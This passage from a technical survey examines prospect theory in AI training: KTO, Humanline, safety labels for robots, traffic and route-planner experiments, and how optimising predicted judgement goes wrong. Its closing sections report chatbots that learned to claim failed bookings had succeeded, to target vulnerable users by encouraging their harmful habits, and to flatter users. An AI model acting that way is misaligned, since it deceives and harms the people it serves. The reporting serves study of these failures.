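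In KTO, the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ replace CPT's loss-aversion multiplier. The CPT multiplier applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas $\lambda_U$ applies to any answer with a thumbs down, even if its implied reward is above the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the two conditions to coincide by the end of training, when disliked answers should all have negative rewards.

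The outcome is also unusual because it is the change in an answer's probability since an earlier version of the model. Unlike a commuter, who experiences a ten-minute delay, a user who rates the answer doesn't know how large this change is.

KTO has no probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out because people don't see the full distribution of a language model's answers. That is a good reason not to use weights estimated from stated odds, but users may still misjudge the odds. Regular users learn them from experience and, like commuters, may underweight rare failures. Lepel and Barakat think the omission "limits its power". For a medical chatbot, though, copying users' weights could give rare dangerous answers too little weight in training. A builder who wants fewer dangerous answers can penalise them directly.

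### What made KTO work

In 2024, the main alternative to KTO was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses no reward model but needs pairs of answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one liked and one disliked answer for KTO, and trained models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so even after they discarded 90% of the liked answers and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate.

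They also changed one part of KTO at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO with equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Curve that bends only one way, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |
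| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Disliked answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Liked answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The S-shaped curve and the reference point both help, as prospect theory might suggest. But the version closest to human loss aversion, in which disliked answers count double, loses 22 points on the reasoning tasks. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving liked answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of disliked ones, but suggest giving disliked answers more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output. Under this advice, the weights depend on the task rather than on how loss-averse the raters are.

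The benefit of the S-shape can be explained without psychology. With equal weights, the loss on each answer is one minus the probability that a simple classifier would give to the correct label. This loss can't exceed 1, which limits the damage a mislabelled answer can do. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an answer's influence on training fades as its implied reward moves far from the reference point in either direction. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer 50 units away has less than 3% of the influence of one at the reference point. They argue that this protects KTO from noisy ratings but may also make it ignore correctly labelled answers that are hard to learn.

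The human curve doesn't have this property. Tversky and Kahneman's utility for gains is still 63% as steep at a distance of 50 as at a distance of 1. In that respect, it is closer to the straight line that performed so badly than to the logistic curve that replaced it.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapted KTO to image generators and tried a curve that bends downwards, one that bends upwards and the S-shape. The S-shape worked best here too, but it was the only one of the three that levels off in both directions, so the result fits either explanation.

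Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO as one of a family of "human-aware losses", which apply a non-decreasing function to an answer's implied reward relative to a reference point. They prove that DPO and the clipped loss in PPO also belong to this family. In their tests, these two did at least as well as two methods from outside the family at every model size, though the gap was significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Four methods are too few to attribute the difference to membership in the family. Membership also requires little resemblance to human psychology, since the function can be a straight line, with no loss aversion.

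The best evidence from people comes from human judges who chose between a model's answer and an existing reference answer. They preferred KTO's answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%. The gap between the methods was only about half as large when GPT-4 was the judge, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO may capture something about human values that preference probabilities miss. But with 214 human comparisons for each method, the difference between the human and GPT-4 gaps is only about one standard error.

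KTO also handles disagreement between raters differently from DPO. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy is still more likely to give B if the original model was more than 58 times as likely to give B as A. KTO with equal weights keeps shifting the model towards A, however narrow the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

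### Humanline and the return of probability weighting

KTO and DPO are usually offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of rated answers, often written by other models. Online methods score new answers that the policy writes during training. They are slower but tend to give better results. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) explain this advantage using the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, people's distorted perception of probability. They argue that the model's own recent answers are closer than answers from elsewhere to what people think the model is likely to produce.

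If so, a builder could use old answers and select from them in a way that imitates human perception. Liu and colleagues derive the selection rule as follows:

1. Treat an answer's log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its outcome, and assume that people distort the probabilities of these outcomes as they do with money.
2. Assume that more extreme answers are so rare that their total probability is negligible. An answer with probability $p$ then has a weight of about $p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the parameter of the 1992 weighting function.
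3. Split this weight into one factor for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step.
4. Discard a token if its ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is below $M \times B$, where $M$ is an upper limit on the ratio and $B$ is a random number from a Beta($\gamma$, 1) distribution. The remaining tokens then follow the distorted probabilities.

They then add a mirror-image rule for high ratios and let both parameters of each Beta distribution vary. As these parameters grow without limit, $B$ stops being random, and the rule keeps exactly the tokens whose ratios lie within a fixed range.

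PPO and its successor GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) use a clipped term that stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has changed by more than, say, 20%. Engineers introduced clipping to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues conclude that it also reproduces a human bias in perceiving probability, and that this partly explains the success of PPO and GRPO.

The mathematics gives this conclusion little support. Step 2 makes an answer's weight depend only on its own probability, as in the 1979 theory that cumulative weighting replaced. This assumption may hold for the very best answers, but not for ordinary ones. The final limit also removes the human parameter. With $\gamma$ at 0.61, $B$ has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In the limit, its standard deviation is zero and the programmer chooses its mean to get the desired cut-off, so the same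 argument would produce the same clipping range for someone who perceives probabilities perfectly.

Clipping may even work against the weighting that prospect theory describes. If the log ratio is the outcome, people give the extremes more weight, while clipping stops the tokens with the most extreme ratios from influencing the update.

#### The algorithm and its results

The practical method makes two changes to an existing loss such as KTO, DPO or GRPO:

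- Every $k$ steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy, it copies the policy's current weights into the reference model. With $k = 1$, the reference is always one update behind.
- It limits every token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the ratio enters the loss.

Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 8B Instruct. The offline runs used existing answers. The online runs used the same source of prompts, sampled eight answers to each and kept the best and worst according to a reward model. A GPT-4.1 judge then compared each trained model's answers with those of a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of wins, corrected for answer length:

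| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

Offline training with Humanline matches online training for all three losses. For GRPO, it takes less than a sixth of the time, although the online runs would have been somewhat faster if they had generated answers and trained at the same time.

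The gains depend on the length correction, especially for KTO. KTO's uncorrected win rate rose only from 14.1% to 14.7% with Humanline, compared with 19.5% for online training, while its answers became about 15% shorter. The gains also depend on the quality of the old answers. With a 27-billion-parameter model, Humanline DPO matched online training when it used answers from one source (67.5% against 66.5%) but reached only 56.3% with answers from another.

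In these 2025 figures, KTO was level with DPO offline but between two and a half and four points behind DPO and GRPO in the other three columns. Standard errors in similar runs were about 1.3 points, so most of these gaps could be due to chance, though they are all in the same direction. The team that ran the experiment includes KTO's first author, and it made KTO's data by splitting pairs. KTO is the natural choice when a company has plenty of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but no paired comparisons, and the experiment didn't test that case.

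Most of Humanline's improvement came from updating the reference model. Without that step, performance fell back to the offline level. Clipping closed the rest of the gap. Updating the reference is loosely motivated by the psychological idea that people's standards change as the model improves, but it involves no probability weighting. The random selection rule, which is closer to the theory, did no better than clipping.

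A second test gives further reason to doubt that the psychology is necessary. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, on maths problems, rewarding it mainly for correct answers. Sampling new answers only every 64 steps made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but with Humanline the model solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same as with online training. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the model reasons in language. A simpler explanation is that Humanline's two changes keep training stable when the data are old, whatever the source of the scores.

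Neither paper measured how its raters perceive probabilities or value answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the curve for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". A direct test would estimate both curves for each rater in a group, train one model on each rater's curves, and check whether raters prefer the model that matches their own. Until someone runs this test, KTO and Humanline provide weaker evidence about how people judge language models than about how to train them.

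### Safety labels for robots and cars

KTO's loss is also used for control problems. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train agents on pairs of short recordings of behaviour. People say which recording in each pair does the task better, and separately label each one safe or unsafe.

Gong and colleagues' method, PreSa, applies a KTO-style loss to the safety labels, with the log ratios summed over all the actions in a recording. They interpret this loss as a classifier's probability of getting the safety label right. The agent learns to match people's preferences under the constraint that this probability averages at least $\delta$. A multiplier adjusted during training raises the penalty whenever the average falls below $\delta$.

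With simulated feedback, PreSa's average cost was 0.78, 0.29 and 0.44 in three families of tasks, where a cost of 1 or less counts as safe. A method that first learned separate reward and cost models averaged 1.50, 1.71 and 1.28, but earned more reward in all three. Agents trained with the KTO-style loss alone, using a single label for behaviour that was both safe and preferred, achieved almost nothing.

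In two driving tasks with real human feedback, people judged 85% of PreSa's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for the learned reward and cost models. An agent trained on one overall preference per pair reached 77%, which suggests that asking about safety separately helps. But the test used only ten recordings per method across three training runs.

Gong and colleagues say the weights on safe and unsafe recordings reflect loss aversion. In one family of simulated tasks, they gave the unsafe recordings ten times the total weight of the safe ones, and in another, half the total weight. No human had labelled either set, so these weights are tuning choices.

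### Writing the human model down or learning it

Lepel and Barakat compare CPT with RLHF as two ways of giving an agent human preferences. They see CPT's main advantage as transparency, because people can read and change its curves. CPT also needs little data if the curves are already known, which matters in medicine, where feedback is scarce and expensive. However, the builder has to estimate CPT's parameters precisely, often separately for each field, and these parameters stay fixed when people's preferences change.

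A reward model can learn preferences that nobody knows how to write down, such as what makes an explanation clear, and new feedback can keep it up to date. But it depends on the quality and quantity of the feedback it gets, and training can amplify the raters' biases. It is also harder to inspect, and a high score may reflect flattery as much as usefulness.

CPT and reward models can be used together because they do different jobs. CPT requires a measurable outcome, and a chatbot's answers have none until a reward model scores them. A reward model doesn't specify how to weigh the spread of its scores. A builder could therefore use the reward model to score each answer and apply CPT to the distribution of scores, as in the example of the two chatbots.

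The obstacle is locating the reference point, where gains end and losses begin. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best RLHF policy, but does change the prospect-theory values if the reference point stays fixed. Comparisons between answers therefore can't reveal the reference point. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide some of the missing information, because the score at which users are equally likely to give either is a natural zero. Using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curves would still be a guess, since they were estimated for dollars and a reward model's scores have no comparable unit.

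## Testing whether the agent serves people better

If cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is a good objective, people should be more satisfied with an agent trained on it than with one trained on expected return. Most experiments so far instead measure how well the agent scores on the formula it learned to maximise, which is easier to test.

### The 2016 traffic experiment

Prashanth and colleagues trained three traffic-light controllers on a simulated road network. The first minimised average delay. The second used Tversky and Kahneman's utility curves but did not reweight probabilities, which makes it an expected-utility agent. The third maximised the full CPT value with the 1992 median parameters. All three had the same form of policy and the same learning rule, SPSA. The second and third calculated gains and losses by comparing a driver's delay with the usual delay on that path under fixed-timing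 lights.

Training took 200 steps, each with two simulations of 500 time steps. Prashanth and colleagues then froze the policies, ran each one in 100 new simulations and calculated the CPT value after every run. The histograms in the slides by Prashanth and colleagues give roughly these results:

| Controller trained on | Range of CPT values | Most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | −336 to −156 | −236 |
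| Utility only | −188 to −76 | −101 |
| Full CPT | −43 to 47 | 27 |

The fixed-timing lights scored −46.14 rather than zero, even though they are their own reference point, presumably because delays vary and loss aversion gives more weight to the long ones.

The CPT controller came first, as expected, but the other two did far worse than the fixed lights they were supposed to replace. A controller with the same average delay as the fixed lights would score −236 only if its delays varied more than six times as widely. The controller with that score more likely made the average delay longer, and so failed at its own task. The paper gives no average delays for this test, so readers can't check this.

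The team later repeated the experiment on a network with a single set of traffic lights, using 500 training steps and longer simulations. The controller trained on average delay did much better this time, with a CPT value of 53.3 against 59.9 for the CPT controller. The CPT controller's average delay was 4% longer (116.2 against 111.7). On the one route where the team charted individual delays, the CPT controller avoided the very long waits that the other controller sometimes caused.

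A council could ask its drivers about that trade-off. But the repeat had no utility-only controller, so we can't tell from it whether the probability weights contributed anything.

### Risk for one driver or inequality between drivers

Prashanth and colleagues estimated the CPT value of a path by pooling the delays of all the drivers on it. This treats differences between drivers as risks that each driver faces.

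Suppose ten drivers use a road where the usual delay is ten minutes. Under one controller, each driver loses eight minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 28 minutes on the other. Under a second controller, nine drivers lose eight minutes every morning, and the tenth, who joins from a side street, always loses 28. Both controllers score −3.56 because the pooled delays are the same.

Under the second controller, however, no driver faces any risk. Nine are certain to gain two minutes, worth 1.84 to each, and one is certain to lose 18 minutes, worth −28.6 to her. These ten values average −1.2. The pooled score is lower mainly because the probability weighting gives the side-street driver a weight of 17% instead of 10%, as if her certain loss were a risk that all the drivers shared.

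A city might decide, for fairness, to give extra weight to the driver who always waits longest, but it can't work out how much from a curve fitted to students' bets. To measure risk, the builder should follow each simulated driver over many mornings, calculate her CPT value from her own delays, and only then average the values across drivers.

### The circularity objection

An ICML reviewer of Prashanth and colleagues' paper called the traffic result "not surprising and not so interesting", because the other two controllers had different objectives. The reviewer thought the experiment showed only that anyone who wants to optimise CPT value should use an algorithm designed for it.

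Which agent performs better can depend on the measure. In the longer experiment, the CPT controller came out ahead on CPT value but behind on average delay. Similarly, in Tung and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, the CPT learner did better with CPT users, while the simpler learner did better with users who maximised the average. Each method did better when the measure or simulated user matched its assumptions, and neither experiment used human judges.

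The traffic tests still show that the learning rule works, at least on this problem, even though it follows noisy and biased estimates of the CPT value and could easily have failed to improve on the fixed lights. They also show that the choice of objective affects the result. The controller trained on average delay did not achieve the highest CPT value. If it had, a builder could have ignored CPT. The longer experiment is better evidence for this second point because its baseline was competent.

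Whether 59.9 is better than 53.3 for the drivers depends on whether CPT describes how they judge delays. Prashanth and colleagues assume it does, based on earlier research on human choice, so their experiment can't be evidence for it.

### Gambles that don't isolate probability weighting

In Lepel and Barakat's two-action test, only the CPT agent both chose a certain gain of 2 over an even chance of gaining 5 or nothing and chose the gamble when the same amounts were losses. This switch, which psychologists call the reflection effect, is one of the best-known predictions of prospect theory.

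The utility curve is enough to produce the switch. With their exponent of 0.6, their loss-aversion multiplier of 2.5 and unweighted probabilities, the options score as follows:

| Problem | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | $2^{0.6} = 1.52$ | $0.5 \times 5^{0.6} = 1.31$ |
| Losses | $-2.5 \times 1.52 = -3.79$ | $-2.5 \times 1.31 = -3.28$ |

The result is the same for any exponent below about 0.76. Loss aversion doesn't affect the result either, because it multiplies both options in the loss problem by the same number.

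It isn't clear that the agent used probability weights. Lepel and Barakat describe a curve that gives a 50% probability a weight below one half, but the coefficients in their appendix don't define a valid weighting function under the notation printed beside them. The coefficients leave every probability unchanged if they are read as pairs of slope and intercept instead.

An expected-utility agent with CPT's S-shaped utility curve would make both choices, but Lepel and Barakat didn't include one in this test. Their conclusion that expected utility cannot reproduce both choices is true of the risk-averse curve they used for comparison, which bends the same way everywhere.

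A long shot would separate the two theories. Suppose the choice is between a certain gain of 2 and a 2% chance of 100, or the same amounts as losses. With the 1992 parameters, the scores are:

| Problem | Sure option | Long shot, utility only | Long shot, full CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 1.84 | 1.15 | 4.67 |
| Losses | −4.14 | −2.59 | −8.07 |

The utility-only agent takes the sure gain and gambles with the loss, while the CPT agent gambles for the gain and takes the sure loss. An experiment with these two gambles would show how the probability weights affect the agent's choices, but not whether anyone wants an agent that buys long shots on their behalf.

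### Trading and storing electricity

Lepel and Barakat also trained agents to trade Bitcoin, using prices from May 2018 to March 2022. At each step, the agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out of the market. Its reward was the logarithm of the change in its portfolio's value, after trading fees and interest. They varied the reference point and the utility curve and plotted the CPT score over 100 training episodes, taking the median of ten runs.

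A lower reference point gave higher scores, and so did a lower utility exponent. Neither result means that the agent traded better. A lower reference point counts more of the same returns as gains. A lower exponent raises the utility of a small gain: a gain of 0.01 has a utility of 0.017 with an exponent of 0.88 but 0.063 with an exponent of 0.6, so the score more than triples for the same trade. Scores from different utility curves are in different units, so an investor comparing the agents would need their profits and worst losses, preferably on prices that none of them had trained on. Lepel and Barakat say they aimed to study the model's sensitivity to its parameters, and the scores are enough for that purpose.

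Lepel and Barakat's electricity simulation is more informative because it compares the agents' actual returns. The agent manages a house with solar panels and a battery for 24 hours, deciding how much electricity to buy or sell at real market prices. The best time to sell is around 4 p.m., but an agent that sells too much may have to buy electricity back at a higher price that night. They trained agents with risk-averse, neutral and risk-seeking weighting curves and tested them on 10,000 runs per curve.

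The risk-averse agent kept more electricity in the battery and had the mildest bad days. The risk-seeking agent sold aggressively and had the best good days. The neutral agent had the highest average earnings. So the weighting curve changed both what the agent did and what the household earned, as intended.

These curves don't come from measurements of people, however. One of Lepel and Barakat's risk-averse curves gives the worst tenth of positive returns 55% of the weight, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains gives it 29%. The simulation shows that a builder can adjust an agent's caution by changing its probability weights, but a simpler risk measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR) also allows this. A householder would still have to say which of the three agents she wants.

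### Obstacle tests without a human user

Ramasubramanian and colleagues make the stronger claim that their CPT agents behave more like a person in the same position than an ordinary agent does. They tested the agents in two grids, where the agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles and about one move in ten went astray. For each learning method, they recorded 100 trips and measured collisions and total cost.

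No people took part, and the human user is hypothetical. The only evidence for what she would do is the remark that she might prefer a longer route to avoid an obstacle.

Only the smaller grid tests this preference. It has one obstacle, which carries a penalty of 5, compared with 1 for an ordinary step. Both CPT agents avoided it on almost every trip but sometimes incurred a higher total penalty than the ordinary agent, perhaps because they took a detour. Whether a person would accept such a detour depends on its length and on what hitting the obstacle means to them.

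On the larger grid, the CPT agents usually hit fewer obstacles and had a lower total cost. Someone who cared only about total cost would prefer them too, so this result can't show that the CPT agents share human attitudes to risk. The ordinary agent had probably not finished learning (see the section on training).

A test with people would be cheap to run. Participants could steer through the same grids, paying the costs in real money, while the experimenter records how long a detour they accept at each level of risk. The agent whose choices match theirs most closely could best be said to behave like a human user.

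### Experiments with participants

*When Humans Aren't Optimal*, the 2020 paper on robots that predict risk-aware partners, reports three studies with human participants. In the first, 30 people recruited online imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They would get a $500 ticket if they ran a red light and a late-return fee if they stopped. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), how they described that chance, and whether participants had to answer within eight seconds.

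Most people stopped in every condition, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. They chose the better option in 93% of trials where the options' average outcomes were far apart, so carelessness alone doesn't explain this. CPT and the noisily rational model described the choices equally well when the risk was 95%, but CPT fitted significantly better when it was 5%.

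In the second study, a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Fifty people watched videos of both towers and said which they would build. Most chose the stable one, and again only CPT could account for this.

Both studies made it easy for CPT to outperform the noisily rational model. CPT can predict that more than half of people will choose the option with the lower average reward, and the noisily rational model can't, whatever its parameters. Kwon and colleagues also scored each model on the same choices they had fitted it to. With only two options, there is little to fit beyond the share of people who choose each. An expected-utility model with a curved utility function could also have predicted a majority for the stable tower, but they didn't test one.

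In the third study, ten people built towers with the actual robot. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that modelled them as noisily rational and one with a robot that modelled them using CPT. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the first robot often reached for the cup they wanted. With the CPT robot, they finished sooner and its arm travelled less far, and both differences were significant at the 5% level. In a survey afterwards, they rated working with the CPT robot as more efficient. Their preference for it just missed significance, and the remaining ratings favoured it, but not significantly.

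This is good evidence that a robot helps more when it predicts its partner correctly. The robot used CPT to predict which cup the person would take and then kept out of the way, but it never used CPT as its own objective. A robot that had only counted how often people built the stable tower during practice would have made the same prediction. Smith and Zhang (2025) also varied the robot's model of its partner, in pursuit games with 38 players, and their results support the same conclusion about prediction.

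*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares the risky choices of language models with those of 360 Americans recruited online. It estimates risk preference, loss aversion and probability weighting for both, treating the human participants as a single population. A study like this can show whether a model chooses as people do, but not whether people are happier when a model chooses for them. A model that shares people's biases may serve them poorly, just as a financial adviser who shares all her clients' biases may give them poor advice.

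### A test that would count

A route planner would be a good place to test CPT as an objective, because the experimenter can give different commuters different planners. The main comparison should be between full CPT and expected utility. If commuters simply find long delays disproportionately bad, both would do better than a planner trained on average delay, so beating that planner wouldn't show that CPT is needed.

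The trial could run as follows:

1. Ask commuters to choose between pairs of journeys, each with its own spread of delays. Let them sample trips from each journey instead of reading the odds, because that is how they learn about real roads.
2. Fit both models to some of these choices, and check their predictions on new questions and new people.
3. Train a planner on each model, with the same number of simulated trips, restarts and attempts at tuning.
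4. Assign commuters to the planners at random, without telling them which one they have.
5. Ask how satisfied they are after their trips, and record what happened on the road.

The expected-utility model needs its own fitted utility curve and reference point. In 2016, the utility-only controller used CPT's utility curve without the probability weights, which put it at a disadvantage if a different curve could have reproduced some of the weights' effect. Before the trial starts, the experimenter should also score both planners on both objectives and on average delay. If a planner scores worse than the other on the objective it was trained for, it hasn't finished training. This check would have exposed the weak baselines in the first traffic experiment.

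The two planners must also give different advice often enough to matter. Suppose a shortcut saves one minute on 99 trips out of 100 and adds an hour on the other. With the 1992 parameters and the usual trip as the reference point, the shortcut has an expected utility of 0.16 and a CPT value of −2.4, so the utility-only planner recommends it and the CPT planner doesn't.

This shortcut also shows why measuring satisfaction alone isn't enough. After 20 working days, 82% of the people who take it every morning will have saved a minute each day and never been delayed. A survey then would probably favour the utility-only planner, even if most commuters would reject the shortcut after sitting through the extra hour. The experimenter therefore has to report the harm alongside the ratings: late arrivals, the longest delays, crashes, and whether the same people suffer them repeatedly. At the end, the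 experimenter could show participants the record of everyone in their group and ask whether they would keep their planner.

The trial would have to be much larger than the study with ten people and a robot arm. With about 400 commuters per planner, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average satisfaction. If all 400 took the shortcut for 20 days, about 80 of their 8,000 trips would include the extra hour, which is enough to also compare the harm from each planner.

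Traffic lights are harder to test because everyone at a junction gets the same signal. A city could switch between controllers from week to week in random order, but it should then treat each week, rather than each driver, as one observation.

If CPT predicts the new choices better but users of the CPT-trained planner are no more satisfied, CPT is useful for forecasting commuters' choices, but the planner should have a different objective. If those users are more satisfied and suffer no more harm than the others, the builder has a reason to train on CPT that doesn't depend on CPT's own score.

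## How optimising predicted judgement goes wrong

Training on predicted judgement rewards anything that raises the prediction. A better trip raises it, but so does an error in the human model, a gamble the model overrates, a change in what people expect, or a promise they can't check yet.

### A slightly wrong model

Suppose a route planner can recommend a driver's usual road or a shortcut. The shortcut saves four minutes on nine trips out of ten and adds twelve on the other, so it saves 2.4 minutes on average. With the usual trip as the reference point, the usual road scores 0. The shortcut's CPT value depends on the loss-aversion multiplier λ and on how strongly the driver distorts probabilities:

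| Probability weights | λ = 1.31 | λ = 1.955 | λ = 2.25 | λ at which the advice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 medians | 0.43 | −0.55 | −1.00 | 1.59 |
| Milder (0.8 for gains and losses) | 1.15 | 0.32 | −0.06 | 2.21 |
| None | 1.88 | 1.31 | 1.04 | 3.42 |

All three values of λ are published estimates. With the 1992 parameters, the planner recommends the usual road. Either lowering λ to 1.31 or dropping the probability weights makes it recommend the shortcut instead. A builder who copies the 1992 figures gets the −1.00 in the top row, but the bottom row may better describe a driver who knows the shortcut from experience.

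The training record doesn't show this kind of error, because the agent does well on the model it has. To find it, the builder has to score the options again under other plausible parameters. If the nine versions are equally likely, the shortcut's average score is 0.50 and the planner should recommend it. If the planner instead picks the option with the best worst case, it recommends the usual road. That rule always favours the status quo, which scores 0 in every version, and here it adds an average of 2.4 minutes to each of the driver's trips. When the versions lead to different recommendations, it is probably better to ask her.

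Errors in the model of human judgement become more dangerous as the agent compares more policies. With only two policies, an error can at worst lead the agent to choose the worse one. With thousands, the policy with the highest score is likely to be one that the model overrates.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot that went through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Its developers used learned reward models to predict which replies people would prefer. For version 12, the reward model trained on user conversations rated the new replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, rated them higher in only 43.7%. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis.

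The disagreement between the two reward models was the warning sign. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as suspect. This limits how much each version can improve, and the main evidence for the threshold is that the next three versions did better. The threshold also protects only engagement, which a chatbot could raise by being hard to stop using.

### Manufactured gambles

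To illustrate probability weighting, Prashanth and colleagues say that people usually prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars to a sure dollar. With the 1992 parameters, the long shot has a value of

$$w^+(10^{-6}) \times 1{,}000{,}000^{0.88} = 0.000219 \times 190{,}546 = 41.7,$$

compared with 1 for the sure dollar. It is worth as much as a certain $69, though it pays $1 on average. The figure is an extrapolation far beyond the tested probabilities, but an agent that maximises the formula will act on it all the same.

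Suppose a shop owes each of its million customers a €1 loyalty bonus. An agent that maximises the customers' CPT value can replace the bonuses with a lottery for a single prize of €1,000,000, which raises the score per customer from 1 to about 42 at no extra cost to the shop. If the agent must also save the shop money, it can shrink the prize to €14,500, which still scores slightly higher than giving everyone €1. The customers together then receive €985,500 less, which the shop keeps.

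An agent that buys on a client's behalf makes the same mistake. Even if it applies full loss aversion to the price of a losing ticket, it will pay up to about €27 for a one-in-a-million chance of €1,000,000. If the agents of a million clients each buy a €20 ticket, the clients pay €20 million in total and one of them gets €1 million back. The clients lose an average of €19 each to the seller, although every agent records an improvement.

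The agent overinsures against losses. It treats a one-in-a-million risk of losing €1,000,000 as equal to a certain loss of nearly €20, so it will pay €19 for insurance against a risk that costs €1 on average. It can also create a gamble without a seller, because randomising its own actions can raise the CPT value.

When this failure occurs, the CPT value rises while the average outcome falls or most people do worse. In the shop's draw, the typical customer gets nothing instead of €1.

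One remedy is to cap the objective loss. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{C}(X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[X] \ge \mathbb{E}^* - k,$$

where $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the best average return available and $k$ is the most that the agent may give up. A small $k$ rules out the €20 ticket and the shrunken prize. It doesn't rule out the million-euro draw, which pays the same on average as the bonuses. To prevent that, the builder can take very small probabilities at face value, which cuts the draw's score to 0.19, or limit how many people may end up worse off.

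The cap also blocks protection that people may have good reason to want, so choosing $k$ means deciding how much they may give up on average for peace of mind. Suppose a commuter would accept two extra minutes every day to avoid a half-hour delay on one morning in a hundred. The delay adds 0.3 minutes a day on average, so avoiding it lengthens her commute by 1.7 minutes a day on average, and an agent with a cap below that can't do what she asks.

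### Changing what people expect

An agent that talks to people can also raise its score by moving their reference point. Suppose a driver loses ten minutes in traffic and judges the trip against the delay that her navigation app forecast. The same trip then has a different value for each forecast:

| Forecast delay | Gain or loss | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | −2 | −4.14 |
| 15 minutes | +5 | 4.12 |
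| 20 minutes | +10 | 7.59 |

If the app's objective uses the forecast as the reference point, its best policy is to announce the longest delay that drivers will believe. An agent can get the same effect by comparing its result with a worse one. For example, an investment assistant that has lost 3% of a client's savings can point out that another fund lost 8%.

A score that rises without better outcomes is a warning sign, and here the forecasts would also drift above the measured delays. The builder can limit the agent's influence by taking the reference point from data that the agent can't affect, such as delays before launch, and by training the forecasts only for accuracy. A frozen reference point goes out of date, but updating it from comparable roads that the agent doesn't control would help, if the city has any.

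### Flattering the judge

When the human model is learned from ratings, an agent can win approval by deceiving or manipulating the rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds of KTO on ratings from users played by other language models. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. In therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. It learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

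The obvious remedies worked poorly. Harmful behaviour persisted in the therapy conversations even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. When a second model filtered out bad conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but tried to talk users out of making them. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, often didn't change. Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the vulnerable ones to be gullible, so the study can't show how common it would be for a chatbot to target vulnerable people. But it does show why a good average can hide such targeting, and why a builder should read conversations from the groups that give the most unusual ratings.

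A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

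Before launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the offline tests looked good, users in a small trial liked it, and no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. It now says that such doubts can block a launch even when the numbers are good. This policy makes releases slower and more reliant on the taste of a few employees.

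User trials are a weak safeguard because people like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got the other version, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat and did not track how the conflicts ended.

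#### When training amplifies agreement

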